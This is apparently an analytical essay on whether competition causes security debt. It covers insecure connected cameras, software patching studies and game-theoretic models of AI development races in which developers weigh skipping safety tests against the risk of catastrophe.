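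The survey also asked makers how concerned they were about cyberattacks on their products. Twelve of the 33 were not concerned at all. Some may have had good reason to trust their security, but one would also expect this answer from companies that lose little when an attack succeeds.

### A test that separates the causes

Any of these causes could explain one insecure camera, but they differ in how security should change when one feature of the market changes and everything else stays the same. The table shows the expected effect of three such changes if each cause were the only one at work.

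| Cause | Fewer rivals | Buyers can see how secure a device is | Makers pay for the damage from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | No change | Better, if buyers value security enough | Better |
| External cost | No change | No change | Better |
| Lack of skill or a divided supply chain | No change | Little change until makers learn or reorganise | Little change until makers learn or reorganise |
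| Deployment pressure | Better | Better only if buyers will wait for a secure device | Better, if the damages exceed the lost sales |

The best test of whether competition matters is to change the number of rivals, and economists have models and some data on this for software markets. Making security visible to buyers would help show whether it is weak because buyers can't judge it or because the harm falls on other people. Making companies pay for the damage from attacks would reveal little about the cause, since it should improve security under nearly every explanation. Even companies that lack security skills would eventually have a reason to hire people who have them.

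In practice it is hard to change only one cause at a time. When two camera companies merge, each loses a rival, but the new company can also afford a larger security team and has a more valuable brand to protect. If its cameras become more secure, any of these could be the reason. Similarly, a security label informs buyers, but it also gives makers who know little about security a list of things to do.

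The hardest case for the race explanation is a monopolist whose buyers cannot judge security. It faces no deployment pressure because no rival can beat it to market. With the costs used above, it earns £10 on each insecure camera it sells for £30. Adding security would cut that profit to £8, because buyers who see no difference would not pay more, so the company leaves security out. External costs do not change this decision, because botnet victims cannot make the company pay for their losses. The company may not even know what is in its cameras, since it can still buy chips and software through a long chain of suppliers.

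A monopolist may keep its cameras secure if buyers eventually discover weak security. Suppose buyers trust the company and pay £35 per camera. The company earns £13 on each secure camera. If it secretly drops the security, it earns £15 per camera until buyers find out and £10 from then on. If they find out after a year, it gains £2 per camera that year and loses £3 per camera in every later year. A company that expects to stay in business for a while will therefore keep its cameras secure. But if buyers never find out, it can keep earning the extra £2. Botnets are often closer to this second case, because an infected camera keeps working.

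Many device makers have little reputation to protect, though companies with rivals can have one. DSIT's contractors checked a list of makers from autumn 2023 and found that by early 2024 many had stopped making consumer devices or no longer sold them in the UK. Some of the top search results on Amazon's UK site led to brands with no clear link to any manufacturer. A buyer who has a bad experience with a device from one of these brands may not know which company to avoid.

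### Whether competition makes these failures worse

The monopolist example shows that weak security does not require competition, but someone who blames competition can accept this and reply that competition makes all the other failures worse. Ng similarly argues that new companies can enter the device market cheaply and suppliers worldwide compete to quote the lowest price. In this race to the bottom, Ng argues, companies overlook security because it costs money.

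The camera example supports this. The monopolist could afford to make a secure camera, since it would still have earned £8 on each one. If rivals enter and push the price down to £21, a maker earns £1 on an insecure camera and loses £1 on a secure one. An owner who wants to make secure cameras can no longer do so and stay in business. Price competition can also lengthen the supply chain. Ng notes that many consumer electronics brands have no design expertise of their own, because it is cheaper to have another company design and build the product.

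The reply is right about prices, but it depends on buyers being unable to see security or having no reason to care about it. If they could see it and valued it at £5, a maker could sell secure cameras for £24 while its rivals sold insecure ones for £21. Buyers would pay £3 more for a camera worth £5 more to them, and the secure maker would earn £2 per camera instead of £1. Its rivals would have to copy it or lose customers. Competition pushes companies harder towards whatever buyers notice and want, so it can improve security when buyers want it for themselves. It does not help the victims of botnets, because buyers gain little from protecting them.

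Competition on price also differs from a race to ship. McFadden and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that makers gain from being first to market, while security testing takes money and time. Munro gives the example of a start-up whose prototype has taken longer than planned. It is running out of money and about to miss Black Friday, so it replaces its security-conscious app developers with the cheapest it can find and drops the security review its investors had asked for. Munro also says that companies often notice a flaw during production, plan to fix it after launch and then forget about it in the rush, which is a clear example of security debt.

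Much of this pressure comes from deadlines and limited money, which a start-up with no rivals would face too. Ng cites an analysis of 382 American consumer-hardware start-ups, 97% of which eventually failed or earned barely enough to service their debts. The top three reasons were weak demand, fast spending and a loss of interest after the first round of funding. None of these is the same as losing to a faster rival, although weak demand can mean that customers have already bought a rival's product.

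The security work that companies leave out can help distinguish a lack of time from a lack of money or attention. Using a shared password saves a little money on every camera, whenever it ships, while skipping a month of break-in tests saves a month. If deployment pressure were the main cause, companies should neglect the slow jobs most and mostly get the quick ones done. But switching on hardening is a quick job, and CITL found no company that steadily got better at it, which a race to ship does not explain well.

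## How competition affects security in software markets

Economists have studied how the number of rivals affects security in software markets, using models and records of how quickly companies fixed known flaws. They found that competition can improve security, because a company that neglects it can lose customers to rivals, but can also weaken it, because a company with rivals has fewer customers to fund its security team.

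### Selling first and fixing later

A software company whose program still has bugs can delay the release, or it can release now and send patches later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang model this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A patch costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use the program or a million, since sending another copy costs almost nothing. A company with a large market therefore gains more by releasing early, with more bugs, and patching afterwards.

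Suppose releasing a month early earns a company an extra £0.50 per user. The early version has a flaw that the company would have removed during that month, and patching it after release costs £50,000. With 20,000 users, the early release brings in only £10,000, so the company waits, but with a million users it brings in £500,000, so the company releases early. A toaster company can't spread the cost this way because it has to repair each faulty toaster separately. If each repair costs £2 and selling a toaster a month early earns an extra £0.50, waiting is better no matter how many toasters the company sells.

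A monopolist in the model releases its program with fewer bugs than would be best for society, but also later. The example suggests why it delays. Suppose 150,000 people would benefit from the program, but the monopolist charges so much that only 80,000 buy it. Releasing early would earn it £40,000, which is less than the patch costs, so it waits. Early release would have been worth £75,000 if all 150,000 people had used the program.

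In a 2003 draft of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang added a second company to their model. With this competition, the company whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in patching.

Security debt can be good for users if the flaws are patched soon enough. Suppose a program is worth £2 a month to each user, and releasing it three months early leaves a flaw that costs each user an average of £0.50 a month. Early release gives each user £6 of extra use. If a patch arrives after two months, the flaw has cost £1 and the user is £5 better off. If no patch ever arrives, the flaw has cost the user £6 after one year and £30 after five.

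A patch protects users only if they install it. *Software Vulnerability Management*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines medium and large American organisations that used Apache, a popular program for running websites. Between 2000 and 2018, Apache's developers fixed 158 vulnerabilities, 28 of them severe, by releasing new versions. Many organisations were slow to update and kept using versions with known flaws. Camera owners, who have no IT department, are unlikely to update faster unless the camera does it automatically.

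A camera that cannot update itself is more like a toaster than like software, since someone has to fix each unit separately. Under the model, its maker should therefore launch it with fewer bugs than a software company would. Many makers did the opposite. In the model, a buggy product costs the company money, through either lower sales or patching. But a camera maker can avoid both costs if buyers don't notice the flaw and the damage falls on strangers. It then sells before its rivals and never fixes the flaw, and the only benefit to offset the harm is that buyers get the camera a few weeks sooner.

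### Why more rivals can mean less security

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled a market with any number of companies, using web browsers as the example. Browsers are free, and most of their income comes from search engines, which pay for users' searches. Because browser companies cannot compete on price, they compete on quality, which in the model means security alone. Users who care about security divide among the browsers in proportion to each one's security. If one browser is twice as secure as its only rival, it gets two thirds of these users.

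The profit of company *i* is its income from users minus its spending on security:

πᵢ = a × [bᵢ + (1 − B) × sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)] − φsᵢ² / 2

- *n* is the number of companies, and *sᵢ* is the security level that company *i* chooses.
- *a* is the income from each user. The model treats it as fixed.
- *bᵢ* is the share of all users who stay with company *i* whatever its security, and *B* is the total share of such loyal users across all companies.
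- φ (phi) sets the cost of security. Because the cost rises with the square of *sᵢ*, doubling security costs four times as much.

Each company raises its security until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The extra cost is φs. When all companies choose the same level *s*, the extra income is a(1 − B)(n − 1) / (n²s). Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives the level that every company chooses:

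s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

The table shows this level for *a*/φ = 1.

| Number of companies | All users respond to security (B = 0) | 10% respond (B = 0.9) | 1% respond (B = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

When all users respond to security, it is highest with two companies and falls as more enter. With two equally secure browsers, a company that makes its browser 10% more secure increases its share of users from 50% to 52.4%. With ten browsers, the same improvement increases its share from 10% to only 10.9%, so it is worth less. Ten companies together spend 80% more on security than two do, but they duplicate much of the work, and each user benefits only from the work on one browser.

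The zero result for a monopolist assumes that everyone already uses a browser, so better security can't attract new users, and that an attack on users costs the company nothing. A real monopolist might lose money or customers after an attack, so the result is not a realistic forecast.

Jo uses *B* for users who are loyal to a particular browser. The formula requires only that these users do not respond to security, so *B* can also include people who choose a camera by its price or picture quality. If almost nobody responds to security, the level of security is close to zero however many rivals there are, so more competition can lower it only slightly. Going from two companies to ten lowers security by 0.20 when everyone responds, but by only 0.02 when 1% do.

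Camera makers also compete on price, so a new rival usually reduces what each maker earns per camera. If going from two makers to ten also cuts income per buyer by three quarters, and all buyers respond to security, the formula gives 0.15 instead of 0.30. This is only a rough extension of the model, because Jo's companies do not set prices, but thin margins should strengthen the effect of extra rivals.

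### Companies that charge a price

de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, compare companies that sell a product with companies that give it away and earn money from advertising. In the main version of their model, two companies each choose what share of their vulnerabilities to fix. Hackers prefer the company with more users, and a successful attack harms both the company and its customers. Only some customers understand the risk.

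Companies that charge for their software fix fewer vulnerabilities than would be best for society, for two reasons. They do not bear all of their customers' losses, and they hold back on security to avoid a price war. Hackers prefer large targets, so customers who understand the risk have a reason to avoid the more popular product, and a price cut wins fewer of them. Better security weakens that reason, so customers respond more to price and both competitors have to charge less.

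For example, if the hackers' gain, the company's loss, each customer's loss and the cost of security all equal 1 in the formulas, the best outcome for society is to fix 60% of vulnerabilities. The two companies fix 40% if no customers understand the risk and only 33% if all of them do. Informed customers make security worse here because their fear of large targets keeps prices up. This result requires a fixed number of customers. If better security also attracts people who would otherwise buy nothing, a larger share of informed customers can improve security.

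Companies that rely on advertising have no prices to protect, so they compete for informed customers on security. They invest more in it than a monopolist would, and sometimes more than is best for society.

The two models give different results when a monopolist gains its first rival. In Jo's model, security rises from nothing to its highest level. De Cornière and Taylor find that security also rises if the companies rely on advertising, but falls if they charge a price. A monopolist that charges a price chooses the best level of security for society if its product is valuable enough to sell to everyone, because any loss that customers expect lowers the price it can charge. Security may improve again as more rivals enter, since one company among many has little influence on the others' prices.

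Unlike the products in both models, a camera in a botnet mainly harms people who are not its maker's customers. If an attack harms neither the company nor its customers, de Cornière and Taylor's formulas give zero security under either business model.

### How quickly companies patch

Outsiders cannot easily see how much a company invests in security, so researchers measure how long the company takes to release a patch after learning of a flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that affected several companies' products at once. It found that a company patches sooner when direct rivals share the flaw, and also when companies in other markets do.

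The companies in other markets matter because once one company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack products that still have it. In an earlier version of the research, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), Arora and colleagues estimated that this threat led companies to release a patch about 24 days sooner. Competition from makers of similar products, whose responses customers could compare, led them to release it 52 days sooner. Companies with 10% higher sales of a product also patched it about 2.5 days sooner, which fits the idea that more users make a patch easier to justify.

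Jo found the opposite effect in the browser market. A 2017 draft of the paper covers 586 flaws that three research programmes reported between 2007 and 2016, three quarters of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Companies took an average of 100 days to release a patch. The number of browsers with more than 0.5% of users varied between four and eight, and a company patched about five days sooner when it had one fewer rival. The final article, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and also finds that companies can patch faster in a more concentrated market.

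Both versions add that this benefit weakens when one company becomes too dominant, but this finding is less certain than the one about the number of rivals. In the draft, only 13% of the flaws affected a browser with at least 40% of the market, and only one of the two statistical methods found a significant difference. In those same estimates, companies took longer to patch more severe flaws, whereas in the draft's main estimates they patched them sooner.

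Five days is also small compared with other differences in the draft. Mozilla patched its Firefox browser about 25 days sooner than other companies patched theirs, after allowing for the type and severity of the flaw. Patches came about 50 days sooner when the research programmes published a flaw on schedule. But the programmes also publish a flaw once its patch is out, so a quick patch can also cause early publication. The true effect of publication is probably smaller than 50 days.

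Browsers on Apple's iPhone are a more recent case, with even less competition. Apple requires every iPhone browser in the UK to use its own engine, WebKit, the code that loads and displays web pages. In *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that this rule stops other companies from competing on security, for example by updating more often than Apple's system allows. Apple argued that other engines could create security risks. The CMA accepted that the rule prevents some browsers from using outdated engines, but thought minimum security standards could do this without a ban on other engines.

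An appendix to the CMA's provisional report, *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming* (2024), compared how long it took to fix flaws that a Google security team found between 2019 and 2023. The average was 72 days for WebKit, which is Apple's compulsory engine, 44 for Firefox and 35 for Google's own Chrome. These averages seem to support competition, but the ranking depends on the measure. Firefox's average covers only nine flaws, and for critical flaws from 2022 and 2023, its users waited an average of 236 days for an update, compared with 84 for Chrome. No comparable figure was public for Apple's Safari. The CMA warned against firm conclusions, and its final decision described the engines' security outcomes as similar. Apple also competes to sell phones, which gives it some reason to keep WebKit secure even though the engine is compulsory.

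### How both findings can be true

The effects that Arora and colleagues and Jo found can both occur in the same market. Arora and colleagues compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies, while Jo compared periods with different numbers of companies in the market. Suppose there are six browser companies and two of them have the same flaw. Each of the two will hurry to fix it, because the other's patch could expose its users to attack and make it look slow. If a third company then leaves the market, the remaining five gain users and have more reason to pay for security.

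The difference may also come from how the companies earn money. The browsers Jo studied were free, while Arora and colleagues looked at many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. In De Cornière and Taylor's model, extra rivals can improve security when companies charge a price and at least two already compete. But De Cornière and Taylor describe the evidence on market structure as scant and mixed, and two studies are too few to confirm this explanation.

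Both studies measure how quickly companies patch flaws, not how many flaws they release, which limits what the studies can show about whether competition causes security debt. Suppose one company releases a program with ten flaws and patches each in 50 days, while another releases a program with two flaws and patches each in 100 days. The first company looks twice as good in these data. But its users face 500 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately, while the second company's users face 200. *Sell First, Fix Later* describes how competition could produce the first kind of company, with more bugs at launch and more effort on patches. So even if companies patch faster under competition, competition may still have increased their security debt.

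### From browsers to cameras

Findings about browsers and business software transfer poorly to cheap devices. A browser company keeps earning money from its users, so it loses income if they leave after an attack. A camera maker earns most of its money at the sale, unless it also charges for something like video storage. Without such a charge, *a* in Jo's formula is close to zero for any security work after the sale, and so is the resulting level of security. Business software also has buyers with more expertise, since IT specialists often choose it, as De Cornière and Taylor note.

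The device market is also much more crowded. Contractors who surveyed device makers for the UK government in 2024 approached 394 of them. With 394 companies and buyers who all respond to security, Jo's formula gives a security level of 0.05. Removing half the companies would raise it only to 0.07. A crowded market could therefore have weak security because of competition, but removing a few companies would hardly improve it.

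The effect of shared flaws may carry over better. Device brands that use the same chip company's software share its flaws, just as the companies that Arora and colleagues studied shared flaws. In principle, the first brand to release a patch puts pressure on the others, but only if they know they use the same software, can update it, and have customers who would notice a delay. The brands that sold cameras with Boa, the abandoned web server, may not even have known they were using it.

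Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of device makers. A good one would follow a product such as video doorbells as new brands entered the market, and compare the firmware each company shipped before and after. It should look at how secure each device was at launch as well as how quickly it was patched. CITL's collection of firmware from 22 companies could be a starting point if someone added sales figures and launch dates.

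Existing product tests offer only weak evidence of how competition affects security. In the European consumer tests, most camera makers offered automatic updates on only some of their models. A company faces many of the same rivals with each of its models, so competition does not easily explain the difference. It might explain it if the models without updates were the cheapest, where price competition is fiercest, or if the company had rushed them out.

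### When competition lowers security

The models and data suggest that competition's effect on security depends on market conditions. Competition tends to lower security when buyers choose by price and features, margins are thin, and the maker earns little after the sale. Splitting a market among many small companies also makes each patch harder to fund. If being first also brings extra sales, companies have a reason to postpone security work, and nothing later forces them to finish it.

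Competition is more likely to raise security when customers can compare companies and will leave those that are slow to fix flaws. It also helps if a company keeps earning money from each user and can deliver patches cheaply. Under these conditions, a few rivals may be better than none or very many, although the monopolist that charges a price in de Cornière and Taylor's model is an exception. Even then, competition may improve patching while making the first version less secure.

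Cheap cameras and routers in the years before Mirai closely fit the conditions for lower security, so competition probably made their security worse, mainly by keeping prices low and perhaps also by rewarding early release. But under the same conditions, even a monopolist would have had little reason to invest in security, so it would have been weak with fewer rivals too.

The second premise, that competition to ship was a main cause of the debt, is therefore unproven and probably too strong. The evidence fits better with the view that competition made the debt worse, and that price competition contributed more than a race to release. This conclusion could change if device makers' records showed that they repeatedly dropped planned security work to launch before a rival. The patch data could not show this, because they begin only after someone has found a flaw.

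## What an AI race is and what models of it predict

Racing to release products first probably wasn't the main reason connected cameras were insecure, but it could matter more for frontier AI, where being first may be worth far more. Researchers can't rerun AI development without competition, so most arguments about the effects of competition rely on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

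### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so adding safety slows a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

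A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

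s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The table shows the risk of disaster for µ = 2, where capability can make twice as much difference to a team's speed as safety can.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
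| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk. More information usually raises it too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader knows the size of its lead and takes only as many safety precautions as that lead allows, which is almost none if the second team is close behind.

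More teams and more information don't always raise the risk. When µ is 10, *e* is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. When capability and enmity are both low, teams can also be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

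Two assumptions make racing more likely in this model than it might be in practice. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up. A disaster is also no worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. A company that feared a disaster more than losing would be more careful.

### Two developers and the tests they could skip

An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the loss from a disaster matters. Two AI developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can run safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it has an 80% chance. Each developer that skips adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which neither developer gets the prize and each loses an amount *L*.

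Let *L* be 100. If only one developer skips, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 62, and its careful rival expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If both skip, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. The table shows what a developer expects from each choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 50 | 8 |
| Developer skips | 62 | 20 |

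The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 12 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and expect 20 each, although they could expect 50 each if both tested.

Skipping the tests adds 22 to a developer's expected winnings and subtracts 0.1 × *L*, so it has no net benefit once *L* reaches 220. Above that level, both developers run the tests even if no agreement or law requires it.

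If outsiders bear the whole loss, *L* is zero for the developers. Skipping is then worth 22 to each developer, even if other people would lose 10,000 in the disaster. Botnet victims bear the same kind of external cost. If the total loss were 1,000, a court would have to make each developer pay at least 220 of it to change the developers' decisions.

In this example, competition is the only reason to skip the tests. A developer with no rival expects 100 if it tests and 90 − 0.1 × *L* if it doesn't, so it always tests. This is because the tests take only time. If they also cost 25 in money and *L* were 100, skipping them would save the lone developer 25 and lose it only 20. It would then skip them for the same reason the camera monopolist left security out. The example shows how a race could lead to neglect, but not that a race is the usual cause.

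### When a disaster would hurt everyone

A large shared loss deters a developer from rushing only if the developer can reduce the danger by being careful. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% whether one developer skips the tests or both do. If its rival skips, a developer now faces the same danger whatever it does. It expects 45 − 0.1 × *L* if it skips too and 18 − 0.1 × *L* if it tests, so it skips no matter how large *L* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It concludes that the shared catastrophe cancels out of the players' decisions, so they race regardless of its size.

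In the two-developer example, however, *L* cancels out only if the rival is already skipping. If the rival is careful, a developer can still prevent the disaster by testing. At *L* = 300, it then expects 50 if it tests and 42 if it skips. Each developer will therefore test if it expects the other to test, and skip if it expects the other to skip. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. Askell and colleagues assume that a company cooperates when doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. By that rule, each developer here will test only if it is more than 77% sure that the other will.

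A blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once disaster is likely enough. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a 10% chance of disaster. An agreement to hold back is then in both sides' interest, and the hard part is checking that the other side keeps to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

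*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading company's AI gets further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. Either pattern can last at intermediate levels of danger. Pacing is easier when safety advances quickly and when the companies care more about future profits.

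Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, information usually makes things worse. The results differ because teams in a single contest cannot react to each other's moves, so the leader uses information only to judge how much safety it can drop. In a continuing contest, a company that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which makes a sudden sprint less rewarding. AI companies release one model after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide here.

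Their model has only two companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, because each bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed adds. This holds if the total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that in a large enough market, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

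Gan also models the time from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three racing companies would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that speed. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. These results show how much a common limit could help if the scenario is right, but they are not evidence for the scenario itself.

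Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common limit, because none could gain a lead and each would bear all the danger that its research adds. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some research private, so the effect would be smaller.

### Why drug makers do not all skip their tests

Askell and colleagues explain drug makers' caution by liability, regulation and market forces, each of which would change the payoffs in the two-developer game.

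- Liability raises *L*, since a developer that expects to pay the victims treats their loss as its own.
- Regulation can forbid a company to sell an untested product or fine it for doing so. An expected fine of more than 22 would make skipping unprofitable even if *L* were zero. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 44.
- Market forces reduce the prize for an unsafe product. If buyers would pay only 40 for an untested model, and *L* were zero, a developer that skipped alone would expect 28.8 instead of 72. Testing would then pay whatever the rival did.

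Askell and colleagues do not test this explanation. They accept that seeking a technical lead may not be the best strategy in such industries, or that some other factor may keep companies from racing. They note that people have raised similar worries about haste in other new fields, such as nanotechnology in food.

All three pressures may be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not be able to measure its safety. A company cannot pay more than it has, so if each developer in the example were worth only 150, the threat of a 220 payment would not stop it from skipping. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country. When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, little regulation was aimed at AI. California and the European Union have since introduced some, but it is much newer than the rules for drugs.

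They model companies as caring only about profit, but consider this unrealistic. Employees and managers may also want to avoid hurting people, which would usually make a company more careful. Companies can also agree on a minimum level of safety work and still compete on everything else.

### How people behave in a race game

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly, but people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played the role of companies in a technology race. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

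In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe. Safe earned 1 and 0.6 units respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were level.

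Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. This maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. Participants in this group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, as did those with a maximum of 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90%. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

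In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore be due to reckless players happening to be paired together.

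The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This was significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). But after choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead tended to be more likely to choose it again.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one. Some probably would have, because Unsafe paid more in every round. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and strangers. Participants played for a few pounds over about ten rounds, with no safety staff, regulator or reputation to consider. The experiment supports the idea that people may rush when a rival does, but it is weak evidence about how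 large companies behave.

Replacing the human players with AI does not solve these problems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and versions of it for three to five players. Models that could repeat the rules sometimes got the state of the race or the payoffs wrong. Results in the larger games also differed between models, so the study found no general effect of adding competitors.

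### Camera makers and AI developers

Most of the race models have a single large prize, so they fit camera makers poorly. Hundreds of companies sell connected devices, and one that launches late usually loses some sales but keeps selling. Frontier AI has far fewer developers, and they may expect an early lead to last. Askell and colleagues explain that an early leader can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and make it hard for customers to switch. They also speculate that a sudden jump in progress could put the leader years ahead.

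In the two-developer game, a smaller advantage to being first greatly reduces the loss needed to deter a developer from skipping the tests. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, instead of 100 and nothing. A developer that skips the tests against a careful rival expects 0.9 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) = 50.4 before subtracting its share of the loss, compared with 50 if it tests. Skipping therefore stops being the better choice at *L* = 4 instead of 220.

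A camera maker with the same small advantage might still skip its tests, because it keeps its sales revenue when its cameras join a botnet. Its expected payoff would be 56 if it skipped the tests and 50 if it ran them, regardless of the damage to strangers. Camera makers gain and risk little by rushing, while AI developers may gain much more but could lose the prize in a disaster. The device record shows what companies do when they lose almost nothing from poor security, so it provides only part of what we need to know about AI.

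The number of companies also matters differently in AI and connected devices. Adding a developer to a race for one prize tends to make everyone hurry, whereas in Jo's model of software markets, extra rivals weaken security by leaving each company with fewer users to pay for it. A small group of AI developers can also watch and respond to each other, as the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. A camera maker that held back for a month would hardly affect its hundreds of rivals, so mutual restraint is probably more feasible in AI.

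### Whether AI is a race at all

Some critics think "race" is the wrong word for AI development. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but argues that this doesn't show speed is in their interest. Grace compares them to cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city that knows only that others are pulling horses in has no good reason to do the same.

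In an earlier essay for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints may break the ice for everyone, including themselves. One side can win a normal arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI, so even a selfish developer might do best to go slowly. In the two-developer game, this would mean *L* is well above 220.

The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify exposing others to danger and to dismiss agreements as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if racing is in each developer's interest. If it isn't, rivals may be willing to slow down once they understand the danger.

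Grace's argument is stronger against the claim that racing is wise than against the claim that companies will race. A developer that thinks *L* is 100 will skip the tests even if *L* is really 400, and if both developers make this mistake, each can expect to lose 40. A mistaken belief in a race can therefore cause the same neglect as a real one. The people in charge may also be right that haste benefits them, because outsiders would bear much of the loss. Grace acknowledges that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune can have different interests from everyone else. Better information about the danger could correct a mistake, but a real conflict of interest requires a change in the payoffs.

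Other critics, writing mostly about the United States and China, object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. An article in Lawfare makes this point, and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Companies can still race to stay ahead if being ahead is valuable.

That value is uncertain. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the leader on AI benchmarks changes monthly, and leading gives no durable advantage. If companies expect this to continue, they have less reason to cut safety work for a lead that will soon disappear. But frequent changes of leader also mean the companies are close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety the most when its rivals are close.

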